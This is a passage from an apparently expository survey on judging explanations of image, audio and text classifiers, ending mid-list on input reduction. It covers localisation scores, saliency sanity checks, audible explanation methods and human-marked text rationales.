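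A good match between a unit and a word doesn't show how the unit affects the prediction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection doesn't test whether removing a "lamp" unit would change how the network handles lamps. It also finds the matches weak. Even the best published examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, few units in the most interpretable network exceed 0.04, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

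The names given to units inside the network also depend on how the dataset is labelled. *CoSy* (2024) lists two limitations of the method: it can use only the concepts in its labelled dataset, and it gives each unit just one of them. Bau and colleagues mention a unit that people described as detecting windows but the method named "chequered". The dataset, Broden, labels textures and scenes only for whole pictures, so a unit that responds to a few stripes in a striped picture overlaps little of the labelled area and gets a low score for "striped".

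### The horse and the source tag

The best-known map that missed the object for good reason appears in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading cues in its questioner's posture.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small visual features in several areas of a picture. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. (A classifier that ranked every horse photograph above every photograph without a horse would score 100%.) Nothing in these scores suggests that the two classifiers work differently.

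They made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs at each step, so that the pixel scores add up to the prediction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, this method did slightly worse than pointing at the centre of the image. For the deep network, the map highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the highest scores were in the lower left corner, on a small line of text giving the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a line. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures often had a copyright watermark, and that neither the organisers of the benchmark nor the participants had noticed for years.

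When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". They show this on only a handful of pictures, but both results suggest that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and neither depends on the attribution map being right.

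A map that highlights the tag fails any localisation criterion. A method that outlined the horse would have scored a hit and hidden the classifier's reliance on the tag. The case is now a stock warning, and people tend to exaggerate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about language models, describes a classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because of the tags. The actual precision was about 80%, and most horse pictures had no tag. In many of those, the classifier relied on the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition.

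Lapuschkin and colleagues made better use of the boxes in the same dataset, using them to study the classifier rather than to grade the attribution map. For each picture, they divided the average positive score outside the object's box by the average positive score inside it. A high ratio meant that the classifier relied on context, as the Fisher vector classifier did when it recognised boats by the water. The ratio is only as reliable as the attribution method, so a surprising value should be checked with a test like cutting out the tag.

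The deep network also had a fault. When the researchers grouped its maps for "aeroplane" by similarity, one group had high scores along the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Inspecting maps one at a time had not revealed this, perhaps because so many of them highlighted the objects, as people expected.

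### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map can find the object for reasons unrelated to the classifier. An edge detector, for example, will outline a bird without any training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some attribution maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, and devised two tests to see whether the maps depended on the model.

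The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. Random weights contain no information about birds, so a map that explains the trained network should change. The second test retrains the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, and it reached more than 95% accuracy on its training pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The map should change here too.

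Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Grad-CAM combines the coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer according to how strongly each affects the class score. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back, produces crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps didn't change in the first test, whatever the researchers randomised. In the second test they changed visibly but still covered most of the handwritten digit in the image, so a reader could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

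The integrated gradients map still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the image remains visible even if the gradients are noise. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the prediction now counted against it and vice versa. When the signs were included, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. A viewer who looks only at where the map is bright will see a bird both before and after the randomisation.

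A localisation criterion measures only where the map is bright. The maps in *Score-CAM* localised objects well even for a network that classified only 22.0% of pictures correctly, although they became cleaner when further training raised the accuracy to 90.1%. A map can find the object even when the classifier mostly fails to name it, so finding the object can't be strong evidence about how the classifier reaches its answers. However, *Score-CAM* passed the first randomisation test, so its maps do depend on the network to some extent.

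Yona and Greenfeld replied that Adebayo and colleagues' results depended partly on their choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it, as a trained network should. The explanation maps for the two networks would then agree even if the explanation method were perfect.

They built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a group that included "baboon" and "payphone". The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and in the examples shown, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the photograph that decided the label. For networks without this training,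 the maps covered both photographs.

So guided backpropagation isn't always independent of the model, and the blanket verdict of 2018 was too harsh. But Yona and Greenfeld present only example maps, with no overall score, and they don't dispute the original result for ordinary photographs of a single object. For those photographs, guided backpropagation still gives a picture that an untrained network could have produced. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods, because passing it shows only that the map responds to the model in some way.

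### Can people tell from a heatmap?

If edges can mislead a researcher, they can presumably mislead a user too. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people decide whether a map fits an object. They displayed Grad-CAM maps as a plain mask, contour lines or a coloured heatmap, and asked participants whether the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

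The style of display affected people's answers. They also agreed more readily with maps that were too large than with maps that were too small, and with maps whose scores were nearly all high or low. IoU has neither bias. For an object of 100 pixels, a map that covers the object and another 100 pixels around it scores 0.5, the same as a map that covers just half the object. So IoU is only approximate even as a stand-in for human judgement, which is what Zhao and colleagues say such scores are meant to be. The ear map from the worked example would probably do badly on both IoU and human judgement.

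A viewer can agree that a map fits an object without understanding the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a photograph of a beagle for which the model predicts "grass" while the map covers the dog. A viewer who trusts the map will expect the model to output "beagle". Other studies test this kind of inference directly. In HIVE, participants see a picture with several explanations and work out which prediction the model made. They aren't shown the correct label, so they can't just name the animal. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants see a picture, the model's prediction and a heatmap, and decide whether the prediction is correct. According to Zhao and colleagues, the results of such studies don't always agree with automatic scores. A good localisation score therefore can't replace testing the maps with the people who will use them.

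### When the evidence is planted

The objections so far arise because nobody knows whether the classifier used the object in the box. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by making their own pictures.

To build the BAM dataset, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was between a third and a half the size of the scene and appeared at a random position. They made 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. Because every object appears equally often in every kind of scene, neither gives a clue to the other. They then trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes, using the same pictures.

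They checked that the two networks used different evidence. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to chance while the scene classifier lost no accuracy. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the reverse happened. The pasted objects slightly hindered the scene classifier, whose confidence rose in 86.7% of the correctly classified pictures when the object was removed.

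A map for the scene classifier that highlights the dog is therefore wrong, however natural it looks. Yang and Kim measure this error in three ways:

- The model contrast score is the average score of the object's pixels for the object classifier minus their average score for the scene classifier. It should be large.
- The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which the region of the dog scores lower with the dog there than with the original scenery. It should be high, because the scenery was more useful to the scene classifier.
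- The input independence rate uses a patch that still looks like a dog but that the researchers have adjusted until it barely affects the output. It is the share of pictures in which adding the patch leaves the region's score nearly unchanged.

Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant objects, and that the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. All three measures test for one kind of mistake, a high score on something unimportant, so a map that left out something important in the scene could still do well.

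For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues instead used pictures of three to ten simple solids, such as spheres and cubes, on a plain grey surface. The network has to answer questions about them, such as what colour a particular object is. Different questions about the same picture can have different relevant objects, so a map that always highlighted the most prominent object would often be wrong. The test set contains 10,000 pictures, with 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 more complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating several objects. A program generated both the scenes and the questions, so it could also mark the relevant pixels exactly.

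Arras and colleagues reject localisation as a test of explanations for ordinary photographs but rely on it here. They argue that the surface is the same in every picture and carries no information, so the network has to get its answer from the objects. They also placed objects close together or partly behind one another, because a network might otherwise recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

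They avoided IoU because a network may need only part of an object. Their first measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that falls on the relevant objects, the same calculation as the energy-based pointing game. Their second, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the relevant objects, where K is the number of pixels in those objects. By the first measure, a map with all its scores on one corner of a cube gets the maximum of 1 and beats a map that spreads them over the cube and its neighbour. The corner map can score lower on the second measure, because the corner supplies only some of the K pixels and the rest, which all score zero, could lie anywhere. They used these measures to compare ten attribution methods on one network, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons on photographs.

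This defence works better for a network's answers in general than for a single answer. If nothing outside a region helps to predict the answer, a network that answers well must be using something inside it, and a map that points elsewhere misses that evidence. But a network could answer a question about the cube's colour by using the sphere, and be right only because both are red. An accurate map would then highlight the sphere, and CLEVR-XAI would count that as an error.

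FunnyBirds, the set of artificial birds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used, lets researchers test explanations of single answers more directly, because they can remove a part of a bird and see how the network's output changes. If the network relied on the beak, the map should mark the beak, and a map that covers the entire bird is too large. In an ordinary photograph annotated only with a box around the bird, that same map would get a nearly perfect IoU.

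## Should an explanation of a sound be seen or heard?

A box can mark a bird in a photograph because a solid object hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel on the bird belongs to the bird alone. Sounds don't hide one another, so if the bird sings while a car passes, the microphone records the sum of the two. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) treats this lack of occlusion as a defining difference between audio and images. Many audio classifiers nevertheless work on a picture of the sound, so researchers could easily reuse explanation methods designed for photographs.

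### Turning sound into a picture

A waveform is the raw recording, a list of numbers giving the height of the sound wave at successive instants. To make a spectrogram, a program takes a short window of the waveform, measures how strongly each frequency is present, moves the window along and repeats. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, made spectrograms from one-second recordings of 8,000 samples each, using a window of 455 samples (about 57 milliseconds) that moved 35 samples at a time. They cropped each spectrogram to 227 by 227 cells and gave it to AlexNet, a network designed for photographs.

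Each cell has a strength and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle), but the picture shows only the strength. A mel-spectrogram also merges neighbouring frequencies into bands that widen as pitch rises, roughly as human hearing does. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, note that this compact input often improves a classifier but can't be turned back into sound, because the merging discards detail.

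A heatmap looks the same on a spectrogram as on a photograph, but most people can't recognise a sound from its spectrogram, even one they would know by ear, such as a dog's bark. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) makes this point about ordinary users. Position also matters more in a spectrogram, where moving a voice up raises its pitch, than in a photograph, where a cow moved towards the top is still a cow. And a single sung note appears in a spectrogram as a stack of separate stripes, at its lowest frequency (the fundamental) and at multiples of it (the harmonics).

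### Maps of spoken digits

Becker and colleagues tested such heatmaps on AudioMNIST, their collection of 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits zero to nine. They trained one AlexNet to recognise the digit and another to recognise the speaker's gender, and both were right about 96% of the time. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced different heatmaps for the two networks, even for the same recording of "zero". Becker and colleagues found it difficult to connect the digit heatmaps to phonetic categories such as vowels or consonants.

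The gender maps were easier to interpret. Most of the score was at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the fundamental and its nearest harmonics. To check, Becker and colleagues stretched or squeezed the frequency axis so that men's voices had roughly the harmonic spacing of women's voices, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the network usually classified the altered voices as the opposite gender. This is good evidence about the network, but the researchers already had to know how voices differ to turn "low frequencies" into a hypothesis worth testing.

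Maps on the waveform were even harder for a reader to interpret. When Becker and colleagues set the 1% of samples with the highest scores to zero, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 77%. It fell only to 92% when they zeroed random samples, but to 85% when they zeroed the loudest ones, so loudness accounts for much of the effect. The scores contain some information about the model, but nobody can tell from 80 highlighted samples out of 8,000 why it chose a particular digit.

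*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) reports that a later version of the study proposed audible heatmaps, which present the explanation as sound on the grounds that people may understand it more easily by ear. But sounds overlap in a spectrogram, so a listener who plays back one region hears a little of everything in it.

### Separating the sources first

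Suppose a singer and a guitarist produce the same frequency at the same moment. One cell of the spectrogram might have a strength of 5, with 3 from the voice and 2 from the guitar. If the two waves partly cancel, the same 5 could come from 6 for the voice and 1 for the guitar. Covering the cell removes both contributions, so no attribution that scores cells can reveal which of them the classifier used.

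*audioLIME* (2020) therefore uses a source-separation program to split the recording into estimated sources, such as voice, drums and bass, and then cuts each source into time segments. Five sources with ten segments each give 50 units, which LIME switches on and off as it does the segments of a photograph. Each unit is a sound that a person can play back. In a test on two music-tagging systems, the researchers kept only a few of the highest-scoring units and checked whether the system still produced the same tag. It did so more often with audioLIME's units than with those from SLIME, an earlier version of LIME for audio that cuts the spectrogram into rectangles.

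Because the sources are the same for every song, researchers can also add up explanations across a collection, for example to count how often the drums mattered. One separation program used in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* estimates bass, drums, guitar, piano, strings and a residual. If a tagging system relied on a trumpet, the explanation could only point to the residual.

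*Listen to Interpret* doesn't need a list of instruments, because it learns its components from recordings. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product:

X ≈ W × H

Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies, and the matching row of H gives that pattern's strength at each moment. No entry can be negative, so patterns can only add to one another, and they tend to correspond to parts of the sound. A second network estimates H from the classifier's internal activity. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) requires that the patterns, at the estimated strengths, rebuild the original sound, and that the strengths be enough to reproduce the classifier's decision. The explanation is a sound made from the patterns that matter most for the predicted class.

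*Listen to Interpret* stresses that explaining a classifier's decision with sound is different from separating or cleaning up a recording. If the classifier recognised a dog by the street noise around it, the explanation has to include the street noise.

### A mask that can be played

Paissan and colleagues dropped the stock of patterns altogether. Their method, L-MAC, trains a network called a decoder to turn the classifier's internal activity into a mask M, which keeps some cells of the spectrogram X and silences the others. Leaving out the details of the weights, the decoder minimises

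L(f(M × X), y) − L(f((1 − M) × X), y) + R(M)

where y is the class that the classifier chose, whether or not it was correct. L measures the classifier's doubt about y, as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to y. The first term therefore asks the kept sound to preserve the decision, and the second asks the remaining sound to lose it. R penalises large masks.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the kept sound. If it gives "dog" only 0.1 on the rest, the first two terms sum to 0.11 − 2.30 = −2.19. If it still gives "dog" 0.8 on the rest, they sum to 0.11 − 0.22 = −0.11, which is worse because the mask left out a second source of evidence.

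To make the mask audible, Paissan and colleagues apply it to the full spectrogram instead of the mel-spectrogram that the classifier receives. During training, they convert the masked spectrogram to mel bands so that the classifier can take it as input. To produce the audio, they combine the masked strengths with the phase of the original recording and run the spectrogram calculation in reverse.

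*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* tested its method, L-MAC, on ESC-50, a collection of 50 classes of everyday sounds, with added background noise. The classifier was more confident on the explanation alone than on the whole recording for 36.25% of recordings with L-MAC, 8.50% with Grad-CAM and at most 1.63% with the paper's version of *Listen to Interpret* (average increase). When given only the explanation, the classifier lost an average of 1.15% of its confidence with L-MAC and 10.11% with Grad-CAM (average drop).

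The comparison favours L-MAC, because it is trained to do well on almost exactly what these measures count. The comparison also penalises maps that leave very little sound. In a related test with white noise, plain gradients and integrated gradients kept only 1% or 2% of the spectrogram, so the classifier received near silence. L-MAC kept 6%, and its result is more persuasive because removing that part lowered the score for the predicted class by 0.33, almost as much as removing everything (0.34). Grad-CAM kept 18%, but removing that part lowered the score by only 0.28.

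On ESC-50, the classifier gave the same answer to the explanation as to the whole recording only 42% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with an average drop in confidence of 1.15%, because a class that loses almost no confidence should usually remain the top choice. On mixtures of two recordings, the agreement was 81%.

Paissan and colleagues also applied the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. L-MAC's masks lost their focus as random weights replaced the classifier's learned ones, while Grad-CAM's hardly changed, although Grad-CAM had passed the same test on photographs. L-MAC may pass partly because its decoder was trained on the original classifier's activity, so scrambling that activity would disturb its output anyway.

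### Does pleasant audio cost faithfulness?

If a classifier recognises a dog by the first few milliseconds of its bark, a faithful explanation would sound like a click, but most people would rather hear the whole bark. L-MAC includes an optional fine-tuning stage that makes the masked sound closer to the original recording, and so more pleasant to listen to. Its results show how much faithfulness is lost by doing this.

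As Paissan and colleagues strengthened the fine-tuning, the average increase on ESC-50 fell from 36.25 to 32.37, 27.12 and 23.00. They then asked 15 people to rate explanations from 0 to 100, using the middle strength of fine-tuning. The table compares the ratings for five mixtures of two sounds with the average increase on a larger set of such mixtures.

| Version | Average increase | Listeners' rating |
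|---|---|---|
| *Listen to Interpret* | 5.00 | 50.8 |
| L-MAC | 60.63 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 37.62 | 66.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned with stricter selection | 45.87 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the rating by about three points and lowered the average increase by more than a third. In the last row, fine-tuning acted only on recordings whose mask was already very similar to the target sound, and both numbers were better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

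The ratings provide little evidence about faithfulness. Participants knew the predicted class and judged how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with it, while also considering audio quality. This resembles a localisation test that uses listeners' judgements instead of bounding boxes. Because participants compared sounds with other sounds, the study can't show whether listening to an explanation works better than looking at one.

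Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *LMAC-TD*, found that some of the unpleasantness came from L-MAC rather than the classifier. L-MAC uses the phase of the whole mixture to reconstruct only part of it, which causes audible flaws. They replaced the masked spectrogram with a source-separation network that produces the waveform directly. Nineteen listeners preferred the result to both plain and fine-tuned L-MAC, and average increase on ESC-50 rose from 36.25 to 69.75. It was about the same on mixtures (59.50 against 60.63) and lower with added white noise (63.50 against 83.62). So better audio doesn't always reduce faithfulness, although a faithful explanation will still sound unpleasant if the classifier relies on an unpleasant sound.

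### Silence is also a sound

All of L-MAC's scores depend on replacing unwanted sound with silence, since the mask multiplies the unwanted spectrogram cells by zero. Silence may not be a neutral replacement, though it seems a more natural way to remove a sound than a grey square is to remove a cow from an image. "Silence" is one of the 527 classes in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips, along with "White noise" and "Mains hum", so a classifier trained on AudioSet may treat silence as evidence for a class.

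*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested three fills for masked audio on 1,100 AudioSet clips and three classifiers, and found that none of the fills was equivalent to missing information. Replacing the entire clip with zeros led two classifiers to rank "Silence" first, with confidence of 0.61 and 0.33, and the third to rank "Music" first, with 0.19. Replacing every frequency with its average strength over the clip often produced "Mains hum" or "Sine wave". Random noise produced "White noise" or "Static".

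They then covered random parts of each clip, 9,600 times per clip, and followed all 527 class scores at once. Let d be the change in the scores from the completely filled clip to the original, and Δv the change from the completely filled clip to a partly covered one. The part of Δv that points along d is

τ = (Δv · d) / ‖d‖²

which is 0 for the filled clip and 1 for the original. The length of what remains, ‖Δv − τd‖, is the off-axis shift.

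An invented example with two classes, "dog" and "siren", shows what this means. The filled clip scores (0, 0), the original (4, 0) and a half-covered clip (2, 2). Then τ is 0.5, and half the sound seems to have restored half the evidence for "dog". But the "siren" score has also risen by 2, and LIME and RISE, which follow only the score for "dog", would miss this. The off-axis shift is 2 and the total shift is 2.83, so 71% of the shift is off the axis. (The on-axis part is also 71% of the total, because the two parts are the sides of a right triangle and don't add up to 100%.)

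In the experiment, between 41% and 77% of the shift was off the axis, depending on the classifier and the fill. Some of this would happen even with a perfect fill, because if a clip contains a dog and a siren, covering the dog ought to make the clip more like a siren. García-Peguinho and colleagues have some evidence that the fill is also responsible. For one classifier with silence as the fill, the main off-axis direction stayed nearly the same however much of the clip they covered, though it was much less stable for other combinations of classifier and fill.

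A fill can also leave some evidence in place, as the mean colours did with the husky. García-Peguinho and colleagues' noise had the same average strength at each frequency as the clip. With only 2.5% of the clip uncovered, one classifier's score for the correct class was already about halfway between its scores for the filled clip and the original.

Two of the classifiers differed only in their training. One was trained on spectrograms with strips blanked out, and replacing most of a clip with silence disturbed it much less than the other. A fill that suits one classifier may therefore be wrong for another. García-Peguinho and colleagues decline to name a best fill, because the usual tests of faithfulness also need a fill and tend to favour attributions made with the same one.

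Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, make the highlighted region 1% louder instead of removing anything. They then divide the change in the output by the region's area. The small change in volume keeps the recording natural, but the result is close to a gradient score and can miss important evidence when the prediction has levelled off. Dividing by area also gives very small regions an advantage.

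### What no region can hold

Speech has an obvious unit, the word, and *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) uses it to produce scores as readable as those for a written sentence. The method finds when each word begins and ends, silences one word at a time, and records how far the prediction falls. In one example, a model had to identify the action, object and location in the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The word "up" scored highest for the action "increase" (0.545), "heat" for the object (0.550) and "bedroom" for the location (0.997).

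But the same words can be calm or angry, fast or slow, high or low. The pitch of a sentence isn't located in any one part of it, so no mask can remove the pitch and leave the rest. It can only be changed. Becker and colleagues had to do something similar when they rescaled the frequencies of men's and women's voices. Pastor and colleagues make a series of altered recordings, for instance with the pitch raised by different amounts, and compute

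score of a feature = f(x) − average of f over the altered recordings

They do this for pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation. For the bedroom command, changing the pitch had almost no effect. Speeding up the recording lowered the probability of "increase" by 0.19 on average and barely affected the object and location. Adding noise lowered the probability of "bedroom" by 0.97.

These scores measure how the model responds to changes in a recording, not which part of the recording mattered. The score for noise shows that the model fails on noisy recordings, but it doesn't mean that quietness was a reason to answer "bedroom". The scores also depend on which changes the researchers chose to try, just as other attributions depend on the fill.

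Pastor and colleagues tested the word scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the scores did much better than random ones on every task. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was worst for emotion recognition, at 0.311, compared with 0.065 to 0.164 for commands in English and Italian. This would make sense if much of the emotion were in how people spoke, although the tasks also used different recordings and models.

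Timbre and rhythm in music pose the same difficulty. Das and Hitzler describe sounds with labels such as "bright", "noisy" and "soft", which they calculate from the recording, and look for units inside a classifier that respond to combinations of these labels. Of 32 units in a genre classifier, seven passed their final statistical test, including one that responded to sounds that were both noisy and soft. The classifier used 57 summary numbers for each three-second clip. No listeners checked whether the labels fitted the sounds.

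### Asking listeners

Word timings also allow a localisation criterion in time. In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) explain speech recognition by scoring the moments that supported each transcribed word, then check whether the highest scores fall while the speaker was saying it. With the recogniser Whisper, their method scored 0.72 on this test and a rival scored 0.73. Theirs did better when they removed the highlighted moments. A speech recogniser may use earlier words to work out a mumbled one, so a correct explanation can extend outside the word. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people find the explanations understandable.

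Li and colleagues had twenty people listen to recordings in which some stretches of speech were fake, then rate 600 written explanations of what was wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model that accepts audio wrote the explanations, either from the recording alone or from the recording and attributions from one or more fake-speech detectors. The average rating for support by audible evidence was 1.75 without attributions and 3.75 with several attributions from one detector.

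The fake stretches had known start and end times, so Li and colleagues could also check the times given in the explanations. Explanations written without attributions had the best average IoU (0.269) because they named very long intervals. Only 4.9% of those intervals lay entirely within a fake stretch, compared with 49.2% when the language model had several attributions from one detector. Listeners most often chose a third version, with attributions from three detectors, picking it for an average of 1.5 of every five recordings. It also had the highest rating for specificity (4.30), but its IoU was the lowest of the six versions tested (0.134), and only 29.5% of its intervals lay within a fake stretch.

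## When do highlighted words explain a prediction about text?

Text seems to have few of the problems that make predictions about sound hard to explain. Its words don't overlap, each means something to anyone who reads the language, and many models can process a sentence with a word missing. People can also mark their reasons directly on the input. A reader who thinks a film review is favourable can underline "truly wonderful cast", and a program can compare those words with the ones an attribution method scores highest.

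Researchers call the highlighted words a rationale, or a highlight. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets that contain explanations, says a highlight should be compact and sufficient to explain the prediction. A highlight that includes all the evidence is also comprehensive. A reader who underlines only one damning phrase has given a sufficient rationale, but a model may have used another, equally good phrase.

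### Seven tasks and two kinds of score

The texts in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark of marked rationales, range from a single pair of sentences to a full medical article.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or didn't change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
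| Movie Reviews | decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | judge a proposed answer using several sentences | 303 |
| CoS-E | answer a multiple-choice question about common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

To compare a model's highlights with people's, DeYoung and colleagues borrowed IoU from computer vision and counted words instead of pixels. A highlighted phrase matches if its IoU with a marked phrase is above 0.5. They also work word by word. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model highlighted, and

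F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Comprehensiveness measures how the prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how it changes when only those words are kept. Both are faithfulness scores, and neither uses the human annotations.

In the invented review "This film has a truly wonderful cast", an annotator marks "truly wonderful cast". A classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive, largely because favourable reviews in its training data said "film" and unfavourable ones said "movie". Removing "wonderful cast" lowers the probability to 0.78, and keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.55. Removing "This film" lowers it to 0.58, and keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.76.

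| Highlight | IoU | F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful cast" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| "This film" | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The first highlight closely matches the phrase the annotator marked, but the second better explains the classifier's prediction. Token overlap is therefore a localisation criterion applied to words, with the marked phrase playing the role of the box around the cow in the image example.

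As with images, the ranking can depend on the choice of overlap score. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model to select words from film reviews and then classify each review from those words alone. When they also trained it on phrases that people had marked, its IoU-based F1 rose from 0.012 to 0.124, but its word-by-word F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285. The two scores can move in opposite directions because scattered words can each be correct without covering half of any marked phrase.

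Annotators' marks on text are less certain than a box drawn around an object in an image. On BoolQ, individual annotators' marks agreed with the majority's at an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.80 on the much shorter texts of e-SNLI. Some of the agreement comes from the instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. A model that used the first sentence to recognise a neutral pair could therefore never get credit for doing so.

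People don't always use the words they mark, either. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators highlighted words and explained their choice in writing. On average, the explanations included 57% of the highlighted words. Many highlights covered a whole clause when the annotator discussed only a few words of it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that experts and lay readers judge explanations differently, and that an ambiguous text can have several valid explanations, so a single set of marks is a poor standard.

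### Faithful highlights that don't help

Jacovi and Goldberg called for separate tests of faithfulness and plausibility, and better annotation wouldn't remove the need for them. Suppose the classifier had labelled the invented review negative. That prediction would still need an explanation, but "truly wonderful cast" can't be the reason for a negative label. A test based on the annotator's marks would penalise any highlight that showed the real cause.

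Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against accepting a model as interpretable because of its design. ERASER includes models with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. DeYoung and colleagues treated the highlights from these models as faithful by construction and scored only how well they agreed with people's highlights. But knowing exactly which words the predictor received may not be enough to explain its decision.

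In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that highlighted words may not explain a prediction, even when one part of a model (the selector) highlights the words and another (the predictor) sees only those words. The selector could decide the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by highlighting the start of a text for "positive" and the end for "negative". The predictor would then need only the position of the highlight. They call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a way its reader doesn't expect.

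Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a model's decision from the positions of its highlighted words alone. For one model of film reviews, the guesses were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For three models that sorted news articles into four topics, they were right between 35% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't show that the predictors used it. Reviewers may just tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

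A highlight can mislead even when its words mean what they appear to mean. In an example from the same paper, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor because it learned from people who would not give "Iran" as a reason. Although the predictor receives only "disappointed", changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. A user who disputed the decision based on the highlight would therefore be arguing about the wrong word.

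These highlights are faithful in the accepted sense, but they still fail at their purpose because they give the reader a false idea of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg don't conclude that highlights should be more plausible. They argue that the user wants to understand the decision, while training a system to be plausible rewards it for persuading the user that the decision was right, as in the Iran example.

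One proposal is to have the model predict from the full text before any words are selected. A selector then looks for words that produce the same prediction on their own, and the system checks that they do. The reader can treat these words as evidence for a decision already made, but not necessarily as all of it.

### A one-word question

The verification step is weaker than it sounds, because a model may give the same prediction for words that no reader would accept as evidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already shown this with a procedure called input reduction:

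1. Score every word by how much its removal would lower the model's confidence, using the gradient as a quick estimate.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat as long as the prediction stays the same.

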